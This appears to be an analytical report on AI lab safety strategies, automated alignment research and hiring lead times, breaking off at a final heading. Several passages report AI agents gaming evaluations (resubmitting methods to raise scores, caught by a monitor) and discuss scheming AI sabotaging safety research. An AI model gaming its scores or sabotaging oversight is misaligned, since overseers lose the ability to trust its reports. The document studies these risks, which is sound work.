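In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Sutskever and Leike expected this method to stop working once models were much smarter than the people rating them.

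They proposed to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, and run it on a vast amount of computing power. The team would first have to make that researcher trustworthy, in three steps:

1. train it on tasks that people can't easily judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging and studying how models generalise to tasks nobody can supervise;
2. search its behaviour and its internal workings automatically for signs of trouble;
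3. train some models to be misaligned on purpose and confirm that the team's methods catch them.

The deadline was July 2027, but the team had less than four years to build the automated researcher, because it would need some of that time to do its share of the work. If it needed one year, the team had until mid-2026 to build and check it. Sutskever and Leike would also count the problem as solved only when they had convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that it was.

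OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Most of the existing alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The company also advertised for successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, because it considered alignment basically a machine learning problem.

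### What failed

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other research groups. The team had used less than a quarter of its four years, so its end is poor evidence about whether the technical plan would have worked. In some promising early research, published in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues on the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4's training, and the trained model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. A strong model could therefore outperform its weak supervisor, though GPT-4 still fell well short of its full ability.

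Staffing was a clearer failure, because both of the plan's leaders left in the same week. Sutskever's position had been uncertain since November 2023, when he and other board members voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had credited as a contributor to the announcement, had already left in April.

OpenAI also failed to keep its commitment, according to people close to the team. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

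Even if kept, this promise was a smaller commitment than it seemed, because "secured to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had then tripled every year, that amount would have been under 7% of the total after one year and under 1% after three.

Someone who starts a four-year project therefore has to consider both whether the company will keep supporting it and whether AI will arrive first. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the milestone comes after the project ends, and a 90% chance each year that the company keeps supporting the project. Support then has a 66% chance of lasting all four years, so if the two risks are independent, the chance of finishing in time falls from 70% to 46%. A project that produces something usable every year would lose less if it were cut short.

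Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiment, later moved there too and co-wrote a paper on the most detailed test so far of automated alignment research.

### DeepMind's preference for methods it can use soon

Google DeepMind's safety researchers also worried about short timelines, but they didn't make an automated researcher their goal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) considered it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. They wanted an "anytime" approach, with safety measures the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them, so they prioritized methods that fit easily into how developers already train and run models.

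Shah and colleagues accepted that this had a drawback. Some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while more improvised methods will be ready sooner but have flaws. Their first line of defence is to train models to be aligned, and their second is to monitor the models and restrict their access in case the training fails. They agreed that automation could speed up safety research, but The Decoder reports that DeepMind saw it as a supporting tool and contrasted this with OpenAI's strategy.

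The approach assumes that AI won't make large, sudden jumps in ability without large increases in the resources used to develop it, which would allow DeepMind to test its methods on each generation of models before the next one. Shah and colleagues planned for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left the new risks of superintelligence for future work. If AI went from that level to superintelligence within months, there might be little time for that work. They answer that AI could then take over more of the safety research, so even DeepMind's plan depends partly on automation if progress is fast enough.

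The team has since moved further towards work that is useful sooner. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that they were "now fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting safety methods into production. They had previously avoided the immediate problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. A newer group called Deep Alignment now works on such problems with Gemini's developers, partly to prepare for short timelines, in which near-future Gemini models would drive AI research.

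The team also dropped most of its work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret, after mostly negative results on practical tasks. It now chooses interpretability projects by whether they help with a specific safety problem. This change would have been harder for a lab that had staffed a long programme around one technique.

Measures that fit existing systems can still take a long time to install. DeepMind uses probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding them to Gemini meant changing many parts of Google's infrastructure. Shah and Farquhar say the company started such work well before it was needed because of its safety framework. So DeepMind still needs a forecast, even for methods that require no scientific breakthrough.

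This has changed who the team needs. According to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Shah said the team's bottleneck had moved from finding the ideal approach to getting obviously useful features adopted in a complicated organisation. That means relatively more demand for software engineers than for machine learning researchers. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expected implementation to take up a growing share of the team's effort. They let candidates use AI coding agents in every engineering interview and expected most of those who declined to fail.

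They still plan to invest in slower research on overseeing very powerful AI, because they think alignment is the only approach they know of that might keep working as models improve. They also admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to some useful work on current ones.

### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's early strategy hedged against uncertainty about how hard safety would be. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company described three possibilities:

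- in optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely enough to prevent a catastrophe, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption;
- in intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it;
- in pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it.

Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, for much the same reason that extra effort matters most in the middle of an S-shaped success curve. In the easier of these scenarios, it might succeed by refining Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, while in the harder ones the best hope might be interpretability. In a pessimistic scenario, it would try to collect convincing evidence that safety techniques don't work, and to warn the world. So it wanted to develop both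 better safety techniques and better ways to tell whether a model is safe.

This strategy means hiring specialists in several fields, some of whom will probably work on methods that prove too weak or unnecessary. Superalignment needed people who could help build one system, while DeepMind increasingly needs people who can change a working product. A portfolio is harder for a small team to maintain, because each project needs enough people to make progress.

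A lab that covers every level of difficulty still has to decide what to do about timelines, since its projects for easy and hard scenarios could all take five years. In 2023, Anthropic thought AI's impact might begin to match the industrial revolution's within a decade, but it didn't attach dates to its three scenarios. It treated its plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more.

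By August 2026, Anthropic had given automation a much larger role. In its summary of a new study, it called automated alignment research increasingly important for safety to keep pace with AI that had begun to build itself. It also suggested that Claude might one day align its own more capable successors, which is close to OpenAI's 2023 plan.

### Automated research on problems with a score

Anthropic had already tested automated research on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the problem Burns and colleagues studied at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented this as a way for models to help align themselves. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap between the two models that a training method recovers. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% under weak supervision,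 the method recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered more problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, invented facts and agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. Agents could see each other's results. A monitoring model rejected methods that used the test data or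 copied answers from a stronger model.

The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one their method closed. For example, improving a model from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no difference on one of them scored zero overall.

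The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one or more of seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison and add that researchers at leading labs might have done better.

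Taking the best of so many attempts also exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average. This exaggeration can't explain why the methods worked on unseen benchmarks, but it makes the size of the agents' lead uncertain.

Anthropic's most striking comparison is on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several agent runs, whereas the 20% averages six human proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and a lab deciding whether to replace its strongest researchers should use that comparison.

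The agents' low cost matters more for planning. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs that trained the models, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. A lab that already has good benchmarks could let agents try many fixes and have its researchers check and refine the promising ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

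In this study, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well in 30 runs as agents that chose their own direction in another 30. If human understanding multiplies what AI can achieve, the researchers' ideas should have helped. However, all the agents began with a survey of published human research and worked towards benchmarks that already defined success, so both sets of runs benefited from human expertise.

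Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of the Superalignment plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the two models had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 156 and 158, whereas OpenAI had hoped to align AI far beyond human ability. The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

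In the main experiments, the monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method, which could raise its score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that tried harder to win could be harder to catch.

### Automated research on open questions

The same Claude model did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget to write a paper on each.

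The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents did much better at engineering. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem themselves.

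The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different approach.

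Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so a fault in one setup probably doesn't explain them. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

Together with the August study, these results support using AI to fix failures that a lab can already measure, but they give little support to a plan that relies on AI to discover which failures matter or to decide whether a new safety argument is sound. AI reviewers might eventually help, because a lab could train agents to satisfy a reviewer that reliably recognised good research. But both papers in the study were poor, so the reviewers' rejections don't show that they can tell good research from bad.

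### OpenAI's automated researcher

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set new targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first target. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

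OpenAI's figures show that its research staff use such systems heavily. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents had still done less work than people. The agents rarely did high-level planning. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. An intern that can do several days' work with direction may therefore still need help with about half of the research tasks that take two to four hours.

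OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target date but made the goal less ambitious. The original goal was a fully autonomous researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In June 2026, Altman and chief researcher Jakub Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's staff. By September, OpenAI was describing an automated researcher that works under human supervision on both AI capabilities and alignment. OpenAI could meet this target without automating the hardest parts of research, so the date isn't a forecast of when people will no longer be needed.

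Even if OpenAI meets its target, its automated researcher will arrive eight months after Superalignment's deadline for using one to solve alignment. OpenAI still says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Whether safety research will speed up in time

An automated researcher that works equally well on capabilities and safety could leave safety no further behind than it is now. Jan Wehner, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, forecasts that most kinds of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. In one of his illustrative scenarios, capabilities research reaches that speed in 2030 and alignment research in 2032. In those two years, capabilities would advance as much as in 20 years at today's pace, while alignment would make little more than its usual progress.

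He bases his forecast on his ratings for ease of automation, which average 1.24 points higher for capabilities research than for safety research. The table breaks down that difference using his ratings and weights.

| Factor | Contribution to capabilities' lead |
|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | +1.18 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | +0.38 |
| Risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | +0.34 |
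| Companies' incentive to automate | +0.30 |
| Available data | +0.08 |
| Length of tasks | +0.01 |
| Need for computing power | −1.05 |

Feedback matters most because a researcher can easily measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to train, but often can't measure whether it makes the model more trustworthy. Safety research's one large advantage is that it needs less computing power, so extra AI labour should help it more. Wehner found that his conclusion held even if he ignored the risk of scheming.

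The best reply comes from a critic who argues that longer tasks will slow capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities research would lose much of its advantage in feedback unless somebody invents faster tests, while many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours.

The reply makes exceptions for efficiency research, which only has to show that a model costs less for the same ability, and for research on a model's initial training, which already has a good, cheap measure of progress. Efficiency research scores 7.09 in Wehner's ratings, above every area of safety, so it could speed up first even if the critic is right about the rest. Chen and colleagues also point out that some of the harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days. Safety researchers would then have the same problem with slow tests, and Chen and colleagues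 worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

Wehner recommends turning more safety questions into problems with a measurable score. In his model, almost all of the difference would disappear if safety research had feedback as good as that in capabilities research. The August study suggests that agents can use such scores well, but people would still have to find the failures that no benchmark covers.

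He also suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research during its first month. If the model made that research ten times as fast, the company could do ten months of work at today's pace in that month, but its capabilities researchers would have to go without the model while its rivals carried on. He proposes, too, that companies commit a share of their computing power to automated safety research. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2023, so a safety team that depends on such a commitment should ask for regular figures on how much computing power it has received.

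## From open post to settled researcher: lead times in hiring

Adding or replacing people takes much longer than the week in which OpenAI's Superalignment team lost both its leaders. A lab has to approve the post and find someone to fill it. That person then has to leave their current job, possibly get a visa and move country, and learn how the lab works before producing anything useful. The lead time of a project that needs new staff includes all of these steps.

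### Approval, search and interviews

There is no good average for how long a lab takes to approve a safety post, or to fill one once approved. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Most of them worked on technical safety, at labs, non-profits, companies and government bodies. Some of the larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. MATS presents its findings as impressions from interviews, not as a quantitative study, and doesn't say how long such limits usually delay a post.

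Once a post is open, hiring speed varies widely. A new alignment team in London grew to eight people with three main projects in about four months, hiring seven researchers at the same time. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals anonymously. The team's research lead thought the proposals and references were the most informative parts of the process, and that interviews mainly showed whether someone would fit in.

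Four months is probably faster than usual. The team belonged to an organisation that had already worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, and it started hiring only after the institute had agreed to fund it. Its account covers building the team but not the research that followed.

At the other extreme, one senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. That case comes from 25 interviews, 18 with experienced people trying to enter AI safety and seven with people who hire or place them. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on hiring in the field, so they may have had worse experiences than average. Seven of the 18 described the field's hiring as cautious, and some organisations reportedly preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad appointment.

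That preference makes more sense on a long timeline. If AI may take over most research in two years, an eight-month search uses a third of the time the new hire could have spent helping. One interviewee said the best hiring processes he had seen at large technology companies made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. A lab with little time has good reason to do the same, at least for posts where a mistake would be easy to correct.

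### Notice periods and non-competes

Many American employees can leave with two weeks' notice, while senior staff in Britain often have to give three months. A non-compete clause can cause a much longer delay by barring someone from joining a rival for a fixed period after they leave. California bans these clauses, but British courts enforce them if they are a reasonable way to protect the employer's legitimate interests. They can therefore affect hiring from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

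According to TechSpot, former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that noncompete clauses often made people working on projects such as Gemini wait six months, and some senior researchers a year. Some spent this time on "garden leave", fully paid but not working. One former employee quoted by Business Today (2025) asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google defended its clauses as standard.

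These reports date from April 2025 and rely on anonymous accounts. They don't show how many people have such clauses, or whether the terms have changed since. Still, any lab that recruits from DeepMind should ask about them early. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing the data company Zeki, that a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic and 14% went to OpenAI.

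### Visas and relocation

The H-1B, the main US visa for specialised jobs, lasts three years and can be extended for three more (JURIST, *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*, 2026). Congress limits new H-1Bs to about 85,000 a year. Employers normally register candidates in March, and those selected can start work in October at the earliest. A lab that chooses a candidate in April 2027 may therefore have to wait until March 2028 to register them and until October 2028 for them to start, 18 months after choosing them.

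Even then, selection isn't guaranteed. The government has replaced the random lottery with one that favours higher wages, which should help well-paid AI researchers. In the new lottery's first round, the two highest wage levels made up about 46% of selections, according to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026).

In September 2025 President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people who need to enter the country to take up the job. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee that December, as AIP reports, but one in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026. Trump extended the fee for another year in September 2026, and a California court blocked the extension at the end of that month.

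By late October the immigration service had begun approving petitions without the payment, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* (2026). Some petitions had waited longer than the 15 business days that employers pay for under the expedited service. The agency says it will collect the fee if higher courts lift the orders. The uncertainty will probably last into 2027, since National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026) gives 14 January as the date of a hearing on whether to pause the Californian case.

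For a leading lab, the delay is a bigger problem than the visa fee. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) notes in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that top researchers can earn seven or eight figures, so $100,000 would add at most 10% to the first year's cost. But a small non-profit may pay its researchers little more than the fee, and LawAI observes that organisations with fewer resources are generally less able to sponsor visas.

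Labs can sometimes avoid the H-1B lottery. A worker who has already been counted towards the annual limit, and has time left on the visa's six-year maximum, can usually change employers without entering again. The O-1 visa, for people with extraordinary ability, has no annual limit. It suits an established researcher with publications and awards better than a recent graduate, and gathering the evidence can take longer than the government's decision. Britain's Skilled Worker visa has no lottery, and the Home Office normally decides applications from abroad within about three weeks. The move itself can take longer, especially for someone with a family.

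### Access, and the first independent result

A new employee needs a laptop, accounts, and access to buildings and systems. LawAI says arranging these normally takes a few weeks in the US government. There is no good figure for AI labs, where a safety researcher may also need access to unreleased models, internal code and a share of the computing power. Tighter security around a lab's models could slow this stage for new safety researchers.

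The last stage is the hardest to measure. Hiring organisations told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or only works well under close supervision. A newcomer may therefore need more than three months to show independence, but nobody in those interviews gave an average for how much longer. The time must also depend on the job, since someone hired to improve a monitoring system could make a useful change in the first month, but starting a new line of research might mean taking a year to find out that the first idea doesn't work.

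| Stage | Known durations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No good figure | Interview reports of limits on headcount |
| Search and interviews | About 4 months for one whole team, 8 months for one manager's post | Individual cases |
| Notice or non-compete | 2 weeks to 3 months, or 6 to 12 months under some DeepMind contracts | Usual practice, and anonymous accounts from 2025 |
| Visa | About 3 weeks if all goes well, 18 months after just missing H-1B registration | Official timetables, which the US has not always met |
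| Access to systems | A few weeks in the US government | LawAI, with no good figure for labs |
| First independent result | Often more than 3 months | MATS Research's interviews |

Some stages can overlap, so adding up the longest figures would overstate the total. Suppose a San Francisco lab starts looking in January 2027 and makes an offer in June to a senior DeepMind researcher with a one-year non-compete. If she resigns at once and gets an O-1 visa while she waits, she can start in June 2028, 17 months after the search began. In the earlier worked example, an extra person-year became worth more in the late case than in the early one at about that delay. If she needs a new H-1B instead, she can't start until October 2028.

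An engineer who already lives in California and needs no visa could start within four or five months of the search beginning. A lab preparing for AI research to be automated in 2027 might therefore do better to hire a clearly less accomplished local candidate than a stronger one who would take longer to start.

### Four ways to fill a post

A lab can fill posts fastest by transferring its own employees, who need no visa, have no non-compete to wait out and already know the company's systems. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

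People with that background can take over a good deal of work. MATS Research distinguishes safety research, which tests new ideas, from implementation, which turns them into production systems. Implementation requires senior software engineering skills and knowledge of a lab's own code. It also involves trade-offs that outsiders can't easily study, such as reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code. Labs already fill most of these posts from inside. Product engineers could restrict access to model weights, log what AI agents do, or install misuse probes like those DeepMind had to fit into Google's infrastructure.

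Security is probably the best match. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) cites an analysis which found that nearly half of the AI lab positions on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills. Very few programmes train people for this work.

A product engineer is much less likely to be able to quickly decide which alignment experiments are worth running, or recognise that a reassuring result comes from a badly designed test. This takes research taste, which the people MATS interviewed considered perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Some engineers will have it, but a lab can't assume that 150 engineers include many experienced alignment researchers. Moving them could free existing researchers from engineering work, which might be the larger benefit.

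A transfer also leaves a gap in the old team because, unlike an outside hire, it doesn't add anyone to the company. The lab has to accept slower product development or hire replacements, though they can arrive later without delaying the safety work.

Most organisations want experienced outside researchers, who can bring a research agenda the lab doesn't have and need less help than juniors. They are also the most likely to have long notice periods, non-competes or unfinished projects, so the best candidate on paper may be the last to start.

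**Fellowships.** MATS and Anthropic's Fellows programme give newcomers several months of supervised research. For the lab, a fellowship is a long work trial. Managers told MATS Research that they learn far more about a candidate from having worked directly with them, or from a trusted colleague's strong recommendation, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

In April 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviewed about three years of published material and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, so the average across programmes is probably lower.

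The lead time depends on whether the lab recruits someone who is finishing a fellowship or someone who hasn't started one. The lab can interview this year's fellows immediately. Someone who applies for a fellowship today has to get in, complete it and find a job before becoming useful, which could easily take more than a year.

**Doctorates.** A doctorate takes around five years in the United States and usually three or four in Britain, so someone who begins in autumn 2027 will probably finish between 2030 and 2032. A student already in their final year could join a lab in 2027. Paying for new doctoral places therefore helps mainly if transformative AI arrives later, while recruiting people who are about to graduate could help even if it arrives sooner.

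The $100,000 H-1B fee has not applied to foreign students already in the United States (Business Standard, *H-1B shock continues*, 2026). They may lose that advantage, because the government has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 that would also cover first-time applicants inside the country (Hindustan Times, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*, 2026).

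### Why money doesn't remove the delay

A rich lab can pay for faster visa processing, more recruiters and salaries that few candidates refuse, but it can't quickly hire experienced people to supervise the newcomers. MATS Research found that the shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls.

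Organisations respond by hiring people who need little help. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, asked hiring managers at more than ten organisations with fewer than 50 staff what they needed most. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. BlueDot and MATS both train newcomers, so they would have preferred to report strong demand for juniors. That makes their findings more believable, although neither sample is large or random.

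This response is reasonable for each organisation but bad for the field. If nobody has time to train juniors, fewer of them become the senior researchers who could train the next group. Suppose 1,000 of this year's fellows took safety jobs and each needed half a year of colleagues' time. The field would have to find 500 person-years of supervision, mostly from the people whose own research is most valuable.

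AI tools haven't solved this problem so far. MATS's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it all. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, though nobody has formally checked how well MATS's previous report on hiring needs, from 2024, predicted what followed. If the interviewees are right, training juniors to run experiments for someone else could be a poor investment even on a fairly long timeline, and training them to judge AI's work would be a better one.

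Rapid growth makes supervision harder still. According to Zeki figures reported by Nolan, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. At those rates, at least 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers will have been there for less than a year, compared with about half at OpenAI and a fifth at DeepMind.

If each newcomer takes up a quarter of a person-year of colleagues' time, Anthropic's longer-serving staff would spend 38% of their time on newcomers, OpenAI's 24% and DeepMind's 7%. The quarter is an assumption, and Zeki's data comes from public information about all technical staff, not just safety staff. Some newcomers are very experienced and could soon supervise others. But at Anthropic's growth rate, even a modest amount of help per newcomer takes a lot of time from the people who understand the systems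 best.

### What a new person adds by a given date

As before, *L* is the lead time and *T* is the time until the milestone. Let *m* be the person-years colleagues spend recruiting and training the new person. If *T* is greater than *L*, the new person's net contribution by the milestone is *T* − *L* − *m*. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them well, and they apply to ordinary cases, not to someone with a long non-compete.

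| Route | *L* | *m* | Net after 1 year | Net after 3 years | Net after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer within the lab | 2 months | 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.73 | 9.73 |
| Experienced outside hire | 12 months | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 8.75 |
| Junior through a fellowship | 18 months | 0.5 | Below zero | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| New doctorate | 5 years | 0.5 | Zero or below | Zero or below | 4.5 |

After one year, the outside hire has reduced the team's output by three months of work and is only just becoming useful, while the transfer has added almost nine months. The gap stays at about one person-year from then on, so it matters a great deal over three years but very little over ten.

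With three years available, an outside researcher who starts later catches up with a transferred engineer if each year of the researcher's work is worth about 1.5 times as much as a year of the engineer's. With ten years, 1.1 times is enough. An experienced alignment researcher could easily exceed 1.5 times on a research problem, but perhaps not on installing a monitoring system.

Hiring can still be worthwhile when timelines are short. Suppose *T* is either one year or three. The outside hire loses 0.25 person-years in the first case and gains 1.75 in the second, so the post is worth opening unless the chance of the first case is above 87.5%. If work before an early date is worth three times as much, because few others have time to help, the threshold falls to 70%. Most forecasters aren't that confident about a date one year away.

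This comparison only shows whether the hire is better than no hire. If the supervisor could have used the same three months to bring in two or three transfers, hiring from outside is harder to justify. The lead time can also be much longer than the one used in the table. If the outside researcher took two years to become useful, they would add 0.75 person-years by the end of year three instead of 1.75.

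Large transfers are also limited by how much time existing staff can spend training people. By the table's figures, 150 transferred engineers would need 15 person-years of their new colleagues' time. If they all moved at once and needed that help in their first two months, 90 people would have to train them full-time. Moving 25 every two months would occupy only 15 people, but the last group would start ten months after the first. These figures are not Anthropic's, but they suggest that a lab announcing a large transfer should also say who will train the people it moves.

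The formula treats each person as contributing nothing until *L* and being fully productive afterwards, though in practice people improve gradually. It also omits the chance that someone leaves.

### Getting technical staff into government quickly

Regulators and security agencies have the same problem, and their hiring procedures are slower. LawAI interviewed practitioners and compared the legal routes the US government could use to bring in outside AI experts for short periods during a crisis. The government might need those experts within days or weeks, but even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months.

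Each route has restrictions. One lets universities and non-profits lend their staff, but excludes companies such as Anthropic and Google. Another can bring in people from private companies, but doesn't let them do the work that the agency's regular employees do. Many lab employees also own shares or options in AI companies, and most wouldn't sell them for a few weeks of public service.

Security clearance can take longer than hiring. LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that the most sensitive Top Secret access takes at least six months and often a year or more. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which rules out many researchers at the leading labs.

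LawAI recommends completing the slow parts of hiring before an emergency. An agency could hire experts, get them cleared and leave them in their normal jobs on "zero-hour" status until it needs them. A national reserve corps would go further, with regular joint exercises and job protections similar to those of military reservists. But employers may refuse to release their experts in an emergency, because that is when they need them most.

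### What a lab can prepare before it needs people

A lab could use a version of the zero-hour idea by finishing interviews now and making standing offers, which would remove the search from the lead time if it later decided to expand. A standing offer wouldn't shorten a non-compete, which starts only when the person leaves their current employer. The lab would therefore have to decide to hire a senior DeepMind researcher up to a year before they could start. Candidates may also take other jobs in the meantime, so the lab would need to make more offers than it has posts.

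Visas also require early decisions. A lab that wants someone to start on a new H-1B in October 2027 has to choose them in time for registration that March. It could also help likely candidates assemble evidence for an O-1, or let them begin in an office abroad. A lab could save time by running a paid four-hour test, based on the London team's methods, before the headcount is approved. The test costs very little compared with an empty post. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research.

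Training supervisors may be the most valuable preparation, because it lets a team absorb every later hire faster. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Suppose a team has five supervisors who can each take on three newcomers a year. Training two more would raise its capacity from 15 newcomers a year to 21, whether they came from a fellowship, another lab or its own product division.

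Finally, a lab can prepare its own engineers for a transfer. It could lend a few to the safety and security teams for a month each year, arrange their access in advance and write down what a newcomer needs to know. The lab loses some product work if transformative AI arrives late, but if it arrives early, the lab can move people who have already done the job. The lead time would be close to zero, and at least as short as for any other route here.

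## Planning for one or two years: proposals and decisions of late 2026

A lab with two years left could still run a hiring round and finish a medium-sized project, but with one year it could do little beyond what its current staff can start now. After METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, several people in AI safety began telling others to plan for close to one year. They doubt that researchers can finish the safety work in time, so most of their proposals aim to slow AI down.

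### Jurkovic's plan for the next year

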